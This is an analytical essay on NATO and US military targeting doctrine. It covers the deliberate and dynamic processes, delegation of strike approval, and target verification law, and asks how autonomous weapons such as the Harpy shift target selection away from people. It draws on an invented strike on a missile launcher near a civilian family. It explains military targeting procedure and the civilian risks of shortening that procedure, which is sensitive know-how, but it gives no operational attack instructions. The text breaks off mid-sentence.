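# Shortened military targeting processes and the chain of decision from commander to trigger

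## How does the full targeting process work, and who decides at each step?

Military targeting means choosing what an armed force will attack, ranking those targets and matching each to a suitable means. In NATO, and in armed forces that follow NATO-style doctrine, it is a staff procedure with numbered phases, boards and lists. It runs from the governments that set a war's aims to the crew that releases a weapon. Commanders can use shorter procedures when they lack time for the full one. Autonomous weapons shorten the process further because, once a person has activated them, they select and engage targets with no further human action. How much either kind of shortening matters depends on what the full process does.

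The reference text is NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), known as AJP-3.9. Edition B, issued in November 2021, replaced the 2016 edition, and an older version dates from May 2008. Edition B still seems to be the latest, since the British government's page for AJP-3.9 lists it and the GlobalSpec standards catalogue marks it as the most current. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), one level above AJP-3.9, describes targeting in nearly the same words.

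Law is only one reason for having a formal procedure. NATO starts from the need to turn a campaign plan into tactical actions. If the air, land and naval commanders each pick their own targets, two of them may bomb the same bridge, or one may destroy a bridge that another needs to cross. A single ranked list of targets helps prevent this. An alliance also has a political reason, since each government keeps the right to limit what its own forces attack, and somebody has to check those limits before aircraft take off. NATO also wants formal records of each decision and the advice behind it.

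In *The Current Targeting Process*, Pratzner (2016) stresses that linking targeting to a specific requirement keeps it from being random or arbitrary. He commanded the US Air Force Targeting Center and describes equal demands to speed the cycle up and to slow it down. In every planning effort he took part in over 17 years, the planners wanted more time.

This is how the process is meant to run. AJP-3.9 is guidance, and several allies attached reservations to it. The United States reserves the right to follow its own doctrine where the two differ.

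### The legal rules

The rule of distinction allows forces to target only military objectives, meaning enemy fighters and objects that serve the enemy's military action. They may not target civilians or civilian objects, but civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and they have no common unit, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

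Attackers must take precautions to protect civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be a military objective or the harm looks excessive. They must also do everything feasible to confirm that the target is lawful, a duty known as target verification. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available. The duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes that verification has to come before any proportionality assessment, because the proportionality rule concerns only attacks on military objectives.

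The allies interpret these rules differently. NATO tells its staffs to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States rejects that presumption in its reservations, arguing that it may demand more certainty than combat allows. Two allied lawyers could therefore assess the same ambiguous warehouse from different starting points. For all of them, however, NATO's guidance may be stricter than the law but never looser.

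### Six phases, and who decides in each

The North Atlantic Council, on which every member government sits, is the highest authority in the process. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe is next, followed by the commander of the joint task force (the joint commander), who runs the campaign in the theatre. Under the joint commander, component commanders lead the air, land, maritime and special operations forces, including the units that carry out attacks.

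NATO divides the cycle into six phases.

| Phase | Question | Who decides | Legal check | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's intent, objectives and targeting guidance | What is the force trying to achieve, and among which kinds of thing may it look for targets? | The Council approves the categories and the rules of engagement; the joint commander sets objectives | Rules of engagement, national limits, permitted collateral damage, guidance on protected sites | Targeting annex to the operation plan |
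| 2. Target development | Is this particular thing a valid target? | The joint commander or a delegate, at the Target Validation Board | Distinction, other applicable law and the rules of engagement | An entry on the joint target list, the restricted target list or the no-strike list |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | What could the force use against it, and with what side effects? | Staff recommend | Collateral damage estimate; whether the force can engage the target lawfully | Target nomination list and a draft of the joint prioritized target list |
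| 4. Commander's decision, force planning and assignment | Which targets will the force engage, in what order, with whose forces? | The joint commander, or a higher authority for targets beyond the joint commander's powers | Proportionality and precautions | Approved joint prioritized target list, and a separate list for each component |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Which unit attacks, when and how? | Component commanders and their units | Positive identification; the duty to cancel or suspend | Component orders, such as the air tasking order |
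| 6. Assessment | Did it work, and should the force strike again? | Staff assess; the joint commander decides | Record of civilian harm; a fresh look at collateral damage | Assessment, and advice to re-engage the target or drop it |

The phases overlap in practice. NATO concedes in its 2025 operations doctrine that commanders often have to compress their decisions, so staffs work simultaneously on tasks they would otherwise do one after another.

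NATO wants legal advisers involved throughout the process, from the discovery of a target through validation to the engagement, and it expects them to ask for more intelligence when they need it. They advise, and the commander remains responsible for the targeting. The records of decisions and advice matter most in Phase 2, when the staff first accept something as a valid target, and in Phase 4, when the commander approves an attack on it.

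### A launcher from first image to assessment

In this invented case, a NATO force is fighting a state whose air defences keep NATO aircraft out of a river valley. A satellite image shows a truck with four missile tubes under camouflage netting, parked against the wall of a disused brickworks at the edge of a small town. It looks like a mobile air-defence launcher. A caretaker and his family live at the brickworks gate, about eighty metres from the truck, and a clinic is two streets away.

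Phase 1 was over long before anyone took that picture. The Council had approved "air defence forces" as a target set, one of NATO's example categories for a war against a state. The joint commander had set free use of the valley by NATO aircraft as an objective. The staff had written the targeting annex, which sets out who may approve which attacks, what counts as a good enough identification and how analysts should estimate collateral damage. They had also put the clinic on the no-strike list, the register of places and people that law or policy protects.

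None of that makes the launcher a lawful target. NATO's illustrative categories also include religious leaders, the media and the general public, because "targeting" in this doctrine covers information campaigns as well as bombing. The Council's approval of a category permits the staff to look for targets in it. Whether anyone may bomb a particular member of the category is a separate decision, which in this case is not made until Phase 2.

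In Phase 2, analysts open a file on the object in the image and record its identity, location, function, significance and description, which NATO calls basic target development. In the intermediate stage, they work out what the enemy would lose with the launcher and how he might compensate. The legal question is simple, because an air-defence launcher is a military objective. Confirming that the object is a launcher takes longer, since tubes on a truck could be a decoy or drainpipes. The analysts match the image to intercepted radar signals, and a week of further pictures shows that the truck leaves during the day and parks against the same wall nearly every night. NATO notes that staffs can develop an obvious military objective very quickly, but that a target close to civilian buildings needs more time and intelligence collection.

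The file then goes through two checks. Intelligence staff first run quality control, testing whether the information in the file is accurate. NATO wants them to coordinate this at least one command level above the joint task force, so that the review does not rest with the headquarters that wants the target. A file that passes goes onto the candidate target list. Operations staff then lead target validation, the formal check that the target fits the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and that the sources behind it are credible. The Target Validation Board makes the decision. The joint commander or an appointee chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. NATO also asks for an analysis by a gender adviser before validation, a requirement that the United States does not endorse.

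The board can put a candidate on one of several lists. The restricted target list holds valid targets with conditions attached. The launcher might go there if the intelligence staff were listening to its radio and wanted it left alone for another week. If the truck had turned out to be an ambulance, it would have gone on the no-strike list. The board instead puts the launcher on the joint target list, which holds validated targets that nobody has yet approved for attack.

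In Phase 3 the staff work out how an attack could be done. They measure the target's exact coordinates, compare weapons and produce the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the unintended casualties and damage the attack may cause. NATO uses the American estimation method because it has none of its own. Certified analysts start with the target's position and its distance from civilian buildings, then estimate the damage for different weapons, methods of attack and times. Member states do much of the Phase 3 work because they hold the technical data on their weapons and NATO lacks some of the tools.

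The analysts first estimate that a large bomb aimed at the launcher would probably kill the family at the gate. A daytime attack would spare them only if they were out, and the truck is gone by day anyway. The analysts then assess a small guided missile fired at three in the morning from the river side, so that the brickworks wall stands between the blast and the house. They now expect broken windows and a small risk of injury. If the launcher, its location, the weapon, the direction of attack or the hour changes, they have to start again. The staff use this second estimate to nominate the launcher and enter it in a draft of the joint prioritized target list.

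The decision to attack comes in Phase 4. Representatives of the headquarters, the components and, where needed, the nations meet in the Joint Targeting Coordination Board to review the target nominations. The joint commander then gives final approval, unless he has delegated approval of the draft list to the board. In American practice, by contrast, staff at the air operations centre usually draft the list, the commander approves it, and the centre then builds the air attack plan from it.

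The joint commander must decide both whether he has the authority to approve an attack and whether the expected civilian harm is legally proportionate, two questions that are easy to confuse. According to NATO, the Council authorises a permitted level of collateral damage for each operation, and the Supreme Allied Commander may keep part of that authority for himself. The joint commander can approve an attack whose estimated damage falls within what remains, and must send anything above it up the chain. But an attack well within the limit can still be unlawful because it would gain almost nothing. NATO therefore requires him to decide, for each target, whether the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage, and says the estimate aids that judgement but does not replace it. In the invented case, he weighs a small risk to one family against the opening of the valley and approves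 the attack.

At this point, a nation that provides the aircraft can also veto its part in the attack through its representative, whatever the joint commander has decided. If that representative agrees, the launcher goes onto the approved joint prioritized target list, which NATO defines as a formal order to the component commands to engage the targets on it. The air component receives its share of the targets as a separate list, with the launcher near the top.

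### What Phases 5 and 6 contain

NATO's short paragraph on Phase 5, "mission planning and force execution", mostly describes work at headquarters, not the attack itself. Staffs monitor the approved plan, move resources when priorities change and issue the component orders. At the end of the phase, in NATO's words, "the stage is set for detailed mission planning to engage targets". The squadron that will carry out the attack receives an entry in the air tasking order that gives it a target, a time and a weapon. It may then match weapon to target again, using what it has on hand.

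That paragraph leaves out positive identification, the last check before an attack. NATO's text sets out the requirement outside the six phases, in a general section on "other considerations" and in the descriptions of the tactical methods that component commands use. Positive identification means reasonable certainty, based on observed characteristics, that the target is a valid military objective. The evidence can come from a camera, the radar signals an object emits, a system that distinguishes friend from foe or, for people, biometric data. Identification covers both function and location, so at the brickworks the crew or the analysts supporting them must be satisfied that the object in the sensor picture is a missile launcher and that it is where the order places it.

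Sari describes this step slightly differently, saying that operators determine that the object about to be attacked is the validated target. If the enemy had swapped the truck overnight for another launcher of the same type, the crew would still see a military objective in the right place. That would meet NATO's definition, but it would not be the truck that had been validated. The difference hardly matters for a launcher, because either truck is a lawful target and the blast would be the same, but it could matter a great deal if the target were a person.

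The crew have duties of their own. A component commander must make sure that every target he passes down has been validated and approved, but NATO adds that this does not relieve lower commanders of their legal responsibilities. Those who carry out the attack base their decisions on the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained. If a bus full of people has stopped beside the launcher at three in the morning, the commander's approval does not cover the harm an attack would do to them, and the crew must hold off.

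In the example the yard is empty, the crew identify the launcher and the missile hits it.

Phase 6 assesses the results of the attack, and NATO describes it at greater length than the attack itself. Intelligence staff assess the physical damage (the launcher has burned out), the functional damage (its battery has lost a launcher but may still be able to fire), and the effect on the wider system, which here is the air defences of the whole valley. Operations staff check whether the missile performed as expected, and certified analysts record the actual collateral damage, in this case some broken windows at the gate. NATO also calls for a mechanism to track civilian casualties. The staff then advise the joint commander either to take the target off the list or to strike again, which would require them to reassess the collateral damage first. Here they recommend removal. The later images also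 show that a radar vehicle drove away from the brickworks after the strike, and it becomes a new candidate in Phase 2.

### Software and weapons that take over part of the work

People did nearly everything in that account, though machines could have done several parts of it. The launcher example helps distinguish three kinds of system that should not be confused.

A decision-support system informs or recommends but does not itself apply force. One example would be software that scanned thousands of satellite images and flagged the truck at the brickworks. The US Department of Defense's Project Maven is such a system, and uses machine vision to detect and classify objects in video and satellite imagery. Sari writes that, by definition, at least one human decision stands between the system's output and any physical effect. He finds such tools in use at every stage of the targeting cycle, but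 no existing system that automates the whole cycle.

Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which Sari quotes, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has already selected. A missile that steers itself onto a launcher that the crew has already selected is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance.

The same directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a very similar description, as does the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons, whose draft of June 2026 adds the word "identify". A munition would fit the directive's definition if someone sent it over the valley with a stored description of this type of launcher, called a target profile, and it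 attacked anything it found that matched. Such weapons have existed since at least 1980, when the Phalanx, a radar-guided ship's gun that the US Navy built against incoming missiles and aircraft, entered service. Sari counts more than twenty other states that have adopted it.

The missile and the munition could carry the same warhead and even the same sensor. They differ in whether a person had chosen this particular launcher, the one by the brickworks wall, before the weapon began operating on its own.

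### The order of events

The deliberate process depends heavily on the order of its steps. Analysts first learned of the launcher, and the board then found it to be a valid target. The staff chose a weapon, and the analysts forecast the harm it would cause at that wall. The commander then weighed that harm against the military advantage. His approval became an order before the crew took off, and the crew identified the launcher again before they fired.

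A known target is judged, approved, identified again and then struck, and no one person does all of this. The commander does not see the brickworks on the night of the attack, and the crew do not weigh the family's safety against the use of the valley again. They can rely on his judgement because he made it about the same object, in the same place and with the same weapon, and they use the final identification to check that this still holds. If the crew find a different truck against the wall, or the same truck outside the clinic, the order and the proportionality judgement no longer apply.

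## How does military doctrine shorten the process when time is short?

The staff could take their time over the launcher at the brickworks because it came back to the same wall nearly every night, but many targets do not come back. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, staffs usually need 72 to 96 hours to prepare an air tasking order that covers a single day, and usually have about five orders in preparation, execution or assessment at once. They need a quicker way to deal with a target that turns up after the day's order has gone out.

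In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers, then drove off and hid. Coalition aircraft hunted the launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. Thirty years later, NATO's doctrine still listed a loaded Scud launcher in its sample table of urgent targets.

Armed forces responded partly by changing their procedures. By July 2010, NATO had a manual on attacking time-sensitive targets, which the joint commander designates in advance as usually warranting immediate attack once found. The edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* that replaced the 2007 text added "component-critical targets", which are urgent for an air or land commander but which the joint commander has not put in the top category. NATO added its own definition in 2021.

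The U.S. Air Force notes that when an armed drone detects a target, its crew can find and locate the target almost in one step and may not need a lengthy approval process before attacking. In Iraq and Afghanistan, analysts also used recorded sensor data to trace a target back to the base it had come from. The Air Force now warns that staffs may have only minutes to complete the targeting process for a fleeting target.

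### From scheduled attacks to self-defence

NATO places attacks on an "engagement continuum", which runs from the fully planned to the unplanned. Scheduled targets, which a force attacks at a set time, are at the planned end. On-call targets come next, and for these the staff plan an attack without fixing its time. If the launcher visited the brickworks only now and then, the staff could complete Phases 1 to 4 and keep an aircraft ready for when the launcher returned. NATO counts the planning of such an attack as deliberate targeting, but forces normally carry it out by the dynamic method.

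Dynamic targeting deals with targets that nobody found or chose in time for the deliberate process. It normally covers the current 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide these targets into "unplanned" and "unanticipated" ones. An unplanned target is already on a target list, but the staff did not select it for the current cycle, perhaps because it ranked too low or because they did not expect it to appear. A board has already validated it, so the staff mainly need to find it, check that nothing has changed and get approval. An unanticipated target is on no list, so the staff have to complete every step, including validation, in the time available. Whether the target moves matters less, and the U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to associate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones.

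NATO uses the term "combat engagement" for attacks, other than those in self-defence, that are too immediate for deliberate or dynamic targeting. Combat engagement comes after dynamic targeting on the continuum, and self-defence comes last. A tank company that meets enemy tanks at a crossroads, for example, does not need a target list. In the 2016 edition of its doctrine, NATO stated that combat engagement "is not part of the joint targeting process" and that forces normally coordinate it at the tactical level under the rules of engagement.

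The procedures in AJP-3.9 therefore do not apply to close combat, and NATO says that they do not limit self-defence. A unit under fire may even attack a place on the no-strike list, provided it respects the specific legal rules that protect that place. The law of armed conflict continues to apply in all these situations. Belgium entered a reservation about NATO's diagram of the continuum because the box marked "Law of Armed Conflict" did not extend far enough across self-defence.

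### The launcher as an unexpected target

For dynamic targeting, NATO uses seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. The American version leaves out "exploit" and is nicknamed the "kill chain". The U.S. Air Force maintains that dynamic targeting differs from deliberate targeting in the timing of its steps, not their substance.

Suppose nobody has ever photographed the brickworks. At 14:05 the crew of an unarmed drone, looking for supply lorries, see a truck with four tubes pull up against the wall. Phase 1 has still taken place, so air defence forces are an approved target set and the clinic is on the no-strike list, but the staff have no file on this truck.

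In the find step, staff decide whether something they have detected deserves further attention and whether it justifies departing from the day's plan. This detection does, because NATO aircraft are due over the valley that afternoon.

In the fix step, the analysts identify the object, measure its coordinates, make a first assessment of the risks and estimate how long they have to attack it. The U.S. Air Force wants identification to establish who the object belongs to, what type it is and, where possible, what its crew intend. Here the analysts match a radar signal to an enemy air-defence battery and see that the tubes are raised. By 14:15 they are satisfied that it is a launcher, and they expect it to leave within the hour.

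Allies have disagreed about when identification must occur. In a reservation to the 2016 edition of NATO's doctrine, Italy maintained that forces always acquire positive identification in Phase 5 only when the targeting is dynamic, and that they do so in the fix step. This implies that they may already have it before Phase 5 when the target is deliberate. The 2021 edition lists no such reservation from Italy. The fix step comes before the legal review and the approval, whereas the crew in the deliberate attack identified the launcher after both.

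One purpose of the track step is therefore to make sure that the identification still holds when the weapon is released. Sensors stay on the truck and record the movements of civilians nearby. If the drone loses sight of the truck, the staff may have to repeat the fix step, or even the find step. At 14:20 the camera shows a woman taking in washing at the caretaker's house. The analysts have been watching the brickworks for fifteen minutes, whereas in the deliberate case they had a week of pictures.

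The target step covers most of the work that the full process spreads over Phases 2, 3 and 4. Staff on the operations floor check the rules of engagement, the law, the no-strike and restricted lists and the positions of friendly forces. They choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage and obtain approval. According to the U.S. Air Force, this team must do everything that target validation and approval of the prioritized list accomplish for a deliberate target. The target step can be the longest. NATO's version also ends with final approval and the tasking of a weapon.

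In the full process, the Target Validation Board decides whether the launcher is a valid target, and the commander decides later whether to attack it. In the target step of the shortened process, the same small team considers whether an attack would be lawful and whether to launch one, within the same few minutes and perhaps with the aircraft already on its way. The team still answers the legal question, but its members know that an attack is waiting on their answer, and no board has reviewed the launcher before them.

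The choice of weapon is also harder. Two jets carrying large bombs are five minutes away, and a third with a small guided missile is twenty-five minutes away. The large bombs would again endanger the family at the gate, so the officer who holds target engagement authority decides to wait for the missile and have it fired from the river side. If the truck had started its engine, he would have had to choose between using the bombs and letting the truck leave.

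The U.S. Air Force's claim about timing looks weakest here, because the service itself concedes that staff may give less consideration to fuse settings and the direction of attack, and that an aircraft diverted from another mission may carry weapons poorly suited to the new one. It lists collateral damage, harm to friendly troops and mission failure among the increased risks. Aircrews may also fly into defended airspace without the jamming and other support of a planned attack. At the brickworks, the family's safety depended on the choice of weapon and the direction of attack. The staff followed the same steps as in the full process but had less time to do them well.

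At 14:44 the third jet arrives. In the engage step, the staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order, which the crew must understand before they act. The yard is empty, and the missile hits the launcher at 14:47. For the exploit step, NATO asks staffs to plan for opportunities that an attack may create, and here the drone follows a radar vehicle leaving the brickworks. In the assess step, analysts take a first look at the damage in case the force needs to strike again before the chance is gone. The attack has taken 42 minutes from the first sighting.

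### What the commander settles in advance

The officer on the operations floor could decide quickly partly because the joint commander had already made many of the decisions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the key to attacking time-sensitive targets is "performing as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance". In NATO, the commander records the results in a time-sensitive target matrix, a table with a row for each type of target.

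Each row of the matrix lists the target's priority, the desired effect, who holds engagement authority and the applicable rules of engagement. It also lists the acceptable risk to friendly forces, the authorised level of collateral damage and which staff must help identify the target. In NATO's sample matrix, the top row covers high-threat surface-to-air missile systems. A component commander may approve an attack on one of these systems. If the system threatens the day's air operations or soon will, forces are to engage it with any available asset. The joint commander keeps the authority to approve attacks on loaded Scud launchers, which forces are to attack immediately if NATO troops or key infrastructure are within range. The Supreme Allied Commander holds the authority for a threatening political leader.

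The North Atlantic Council must approve the target categories in the commander's matrix, and any new kind of target that falls outside them must go back to the Council. NATO also tells the joint commander to limit the number of categories, because too many would make the priorities meaningless. The missile rows in the sample matrix take precedence over every planned target, so each attack may divert aircraft and sensors from other work.

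A target can be "time-sensitive" even when it is known and the attack is planned in advance. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a bridge that ground forces want destroyed at a particular moment to trap the enemy. The Air Force also complains that people use the label for headquarters and communication sites that are important but not urgent, and warns that this can distort decisions about whether and how to strike.

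NATO goes furthest in its provision for the gravest threats. The joint commander may accept a higher level of risk and have forces engage such a target "immediately upon detection", provided that they respect the law of armed conflict. They must therefore still identify the target and cancel an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. The force can save time by not waiting for further intelligence, wider coordination or a better weapon, but further intelligence and a better weapon also protect civilians. An order to use "any available asset" against the launcher would have favoured the large bombs that were five minutes away, but the crew or the approving officer would still have had to ask whether waiting for the missile was feasible.

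The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that a commander in a major war may be able to accept more risk to civilians and to his own forces to attack weapons of mass destruction sooner. But in a limited operation, the risk of collateral damage may require slower and more detailed coordination.

### Who may approve the attack

NATO wants target engagement authority delegated to "the lowest practical level" wherever possible, although political considerations may require the joint commander to keep it. A commander who receives the authority may pass it further down if the operation's rules permit. In the U.S. Air Force's example, an air component commander with authority over time-sensitive targets could give it to the director of the air operations centre or the chief of its combat operations division.

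Aircrews can also hold this authority, and for planned missions they normally do once the commanders have approved the order. If the target was not in their orders, they may need clearance from someone outside the cockpit, such as a forward air controller or the crew of a radar aircraft. Alternatively, the operations centre can give the aircrew the authority, along with criteria they must meet before they release a weapon.

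Delegation can give the decision to someone who knows as much about the target as the commander does, or more. American doctrine favours giving the authority to whichever control post has the best picture of the situation. The joint commander who approved the deliberate attack never saw the brickworks that night, but the officer on the operations floor is watching the yard on live video. The officer probably knows less about the wider campaign. If the intelligence staff wanted the launcher left alone so that they could listen to its radio, he would have to find that out from the restricted target list.

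When authority to approve a strike is delegated under NATO's doctrine, whoever receives it must also make the legal judgement, weighing the expected harm to civilians, such as a family at the gate, against the military advantage, such as the use of a valley. The government that owns the jet can still veto its use in the strike, however little time there is.

### Deciding before detecting

Land forces often use a shorter cycle called decide, detect, deliver, assess. NATO describes it as a simplification of the standard process and considers it particularly suitable when a component has its own area and some freedom to act there.

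Most of the work comes in the decide phase, when the staff choose the kinds of target they want, the areas to search and the standards a detection must meet, such as how accurate and recent the location has to be. In the detect phase they find an object, identify it against those standards and track it. They must satisfy all legal requirements and collateral damage limits before delivery begins. For example, an artillery headquarters could decide in the morning that it will fire on mobile launchers in a certain forest and how good the information must be, then wait for a launcher to appear.

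Special operations forces have their own targeting cycle, which NATO considers especially useful against human networks. These forces seek authority to engage after detecting the target and before acting against it.

### Five kinds of saving

These procedures save time in five ways, and a single attack can combine several of them.

| How time is saved | Full process | Shortened process |
|---|---|---|
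| Decisions taken earlier | The commander sets terms for a particular target | He sets priorities, limits and approval rules for a type of target before anyone finds one |
| Decisions merged | A board validates the target, and the commander approves the attack later | One team reviews the law and obtains approval in the target step |
| Decisions delegated downward | The joint commander normally approves | A component commander, an operations officer or an aircrew may approve |
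| Decisions made with less information | Analysts study the site for days and compare weapons | Analysts watch it for minutes and use what is nearby |
| Steps omitted | Boards meet and staffs keep several lists | Staff may act without a board meeting; combat engagement does without the targeting process altogether |

Working with less information probably harms civilians the most. Information can be lost well before the attack, during target system analysis, the study of how an enemy system fits together and which parts of it matter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that planners in a crisis may have to cut this analysis short, but still require enough intelligence to check the target and meet the operational and legal requirements. A short analysis would do little harm to the legal review of a launcher, but only a longer one could show whether a warehouse holds ammunition or flour.

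It is harder to find a step that dynamic targeting omits outright. NATO's account of the seven steps mentions neither the Target Validation Board nor quality control by a higher headquarters, but NATO still expects the staff to finish developing and validating an unexpected target. It does not explain how a small team should reproduce a check that was valuable partly because someone else did it. The U.S. Air Force recommends that staff run the steps simultaneously, which saves time without removing any of them but does not add a second reviewer.

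Early decisions pose a different problem because the commander makes them without knowing the specific target. For example, when he authorises a level of collateral damage for strikes on surface-to-air missile launchers, he does not know that one will be parked eighty metres from a caretaker's family. In dynamic targeting, an officer with the authority to stop the attack still learns about the launcher and the family before the aircraft fires its missile.

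## Which steps move or disappear when a weapon selects its own targets?

In the 42-minute attack on the launcher, an officer saw the truck, the wall and the caretaker's house before he approved the missile. If the force had sent an autonomous weapon instead, people would have decided earlier, before activating it, what kind of thing it could attack, where it could search and how closely an object had to match the target profile. No person would have validated the individual target, estimated the collateral damage where it stood or approved the attack on it. The weapon would have made the final identification.

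Sari explains this division of labour by defining "selecting" a target as choosing among alternatives by some standard, which NATO's process does repeatedly. Sari describes its stages, from the Council's approval of target categories to the crew's final identification, as filters that gradually shrink a pool of candidates. An autonomous weapon applies only the last few filters, after people have chosen the category, built the profile and set the confidence level a match must reach.

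He expects weapons to stay near the end of the process for now. A munition carries far less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters, and software is poor at judging whether a source is credible. The weapon's searching, matching and attacking resemble dynamic targeting more than deliberate targeting.

This account corrects the idea that a machine picks its own enemies, but it can understate the weapon's share of the selection, because some filters matter more than others. People settle what the force wants to destroy when they narrow "everything in the valley" to "air-defence launchers", but the weapon settles who might die when it narrows that category to a truck eighty metres from a family's house.

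How much of the target selection a weapon does also depends on how the crew uses it. A missile that homes on one radar the crew has already picked out only refines its aim. If the crew instead sets it to lock on to any radar of the same class within a search area, the missile begins to select among candidates, and Sari places it among the weapons that do part of the selecting themselves.

### The four parts of target verification

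Sari divides target verification, a duty under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, into four steps, although the article reads as if it were a single act. The attacker has to gather information about the object and its surroundings, assess how reliable that information is, and determine whether the object is legally a military objective. The article spells out only this third step. Finally, the attacker has to confirm that the object the weapon is about to hit is the one examined in the earlier steps, which Sari calls "individuation".

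Much of his argument rests on that confirmation. The article refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean particular people or objects. Agreeing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the thing on the sensor is a launcher. It could be an ice-cream van, an example he gives in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of his argument. Draft rules that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote in 1958 already required attackers to identify the objective itself as well as its category. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place and insisted on looking at individual incidents.

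The table shows who does each part in the three processes.

| Part of verification | Full process | Dynamic targeting | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Analysts collect images and signals, often for days or weeks | Sensor crews and analysts do it in the find, fix and track steps | People study the category and the area before activation; the weapon's sensors gather data on the individual object |
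| Reliability assessment | Intelligence staff run quality control, ideally from a higher headquarters | The analysts and the team on the operations floor judge the data within minutes | People set the confidence threshold; the weapon tests each match against it |
| Legal characterisation | The Target Validation Board decides, and the commander checks again at approval | The team reviews the law in the target step | People characterise the category; nobody separately characterises the individual object |
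| Confirmation of the particular object | The crew make a positive identification just before the attack | Sensor crews maintain the identification from the fix step until weapon release | The weapon matches the object to the profile |

Even in the full process, verification continues after the board reviews the file, because the crew still have to identify the truck. The British, Danish and Norwegian military manuals all require forces to keep reviewing a target after it is on an approved list. An autonomous weapon also leaves part of the verification until late, but no person does that part, and there is no file on the individual object for anyone to have checked earlier.

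The law does not set a number for the confidence threshold. According to Sari, Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United Kingdom gives the target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Sari considers it a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the danger of getting it wrong. That view is hard to reconcile with a weapon that applies one fixed threshold both in an empty forest and outside a clinic. Its programmers could require more certainty near buildings, but they would have to anticipate every such case before launch.

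### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari tests his scheme on two Israeli weapons. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and dives on a target it finds. Before launch, its users program the area it will search. The Harpy flies there, listens for radar emissions and compares each one with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars. If it finds a match, it dives, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. According to an analysis Sari cites, it can search for two and a half hours. The users do not need to know where any radar is, or whether there is one in the area.

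People do the legal characterisation before the Harpy takes off, by deciding that active enemy air-defence radars are military objectives and putting the radars' signatures in the library. The weapon then gathers the data, tests the match and confirms the emitter. Sari considers this a modest delegation for two reasons. The Harpy recognises its target by the feature that defines the category, a hostile radar emission. It also strikes as soon as it has a match, so it does not have to keep track of one object among several.

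Both reasons are good, though slightly oversimplified. A signature identifies a type of radar, so if a neutral neighbour or the Harpy's own side operates the same type, the emission alone does not show whose radar it is. The users would have to rule out that possibility before launch. The dive also takes some time, which is presumably why the manufacturer included the automatic abort. The abort spares a radar that stops transmitting, but it does not protect a family that walks up to one that is still transmitting.

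For the second weapon, Sari describes both a real munition, the SPICE-250 guided bomb, and an imagined use of it. Its manufacturer, Rafael, announced in 2019 that the bomb could recognise targets automatically. The software learns what a type of target looks like before the strike, then compares the camera picture with this description as the bomb approaches. In the use that Rafael describes, however, the pilot selects the type of target during the flight and allocates a particular target to each bomb. Rafael says the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack another. The company mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target only as a possible upgrade.

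In the documented use, each bomb is allocated a target, which makes it close to a semi-autonomous weapon. Sari then assumes a different case, in which a weapon like the SPICE-250 searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns at unknown positions. It classifies what it detects, ranks the matches, distributes its attack among them and tracks each chosen object until impact. His longer paper clearly marks this as an assumption. The Lieber Institute version leaves the assumption out and presents the SPICE-250 as a "fielded" system that confirms its own targets, so someone who reads only that version could easily credit the bomb with more independence than Rafael has claimed for it.

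The hypothetical weapon would do more of the verification than the Harpy, though people would again characterise the categories in advance and set the threshold. It would recognise a self-propelled gun by visual features such as the shape of its hull and the length of its barrel, but those features are not what makes the gun a military objective in law. The weapon would be only as reliable as the match between the two. A farm vehicle with a long boom, for example, might have the right outline. The weapon would also have to follow one object among several for some time, and it might identify a gun correctly, lose sight of it behind a barn and then follow a tractor by mistake.

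Finally, Sari worries that a weapon that learns might alter its own profile or threshold, and thereby change the legal category that people had fixed. If the weapon did this in flight, nobody could say what they had authorised. But Rafael describes the learning as happening before the strike, which suggests that people could test the finished profile before using it.

### An autonomous munition over the valley

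In another version of the brickworks example, the drone crew never saw the launcher. NATO's sensors have picked up an air-defence radar somewhere in the valley, but it went silent before anyone could locate it. The staff decide to send a loitering munition with a camera. They give it a target profile of a truck with four missile tubes and a search area ten kilometres by ten, which includes the town, the brickworks, the clinic and a stretch of main road. The munition may search for ninety minutes, and it cannot send pictures back. An officer activates it at 14:30.

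A good deal is already settled. The approved target set and the no-strike list are the same as before, and the staff have programmed the munition to stay away from the clinic. Engineers have built the profile, and the staff have chosen the confidence threshold, the search box, the time limit and the warhead. At activation, nobody has decided:

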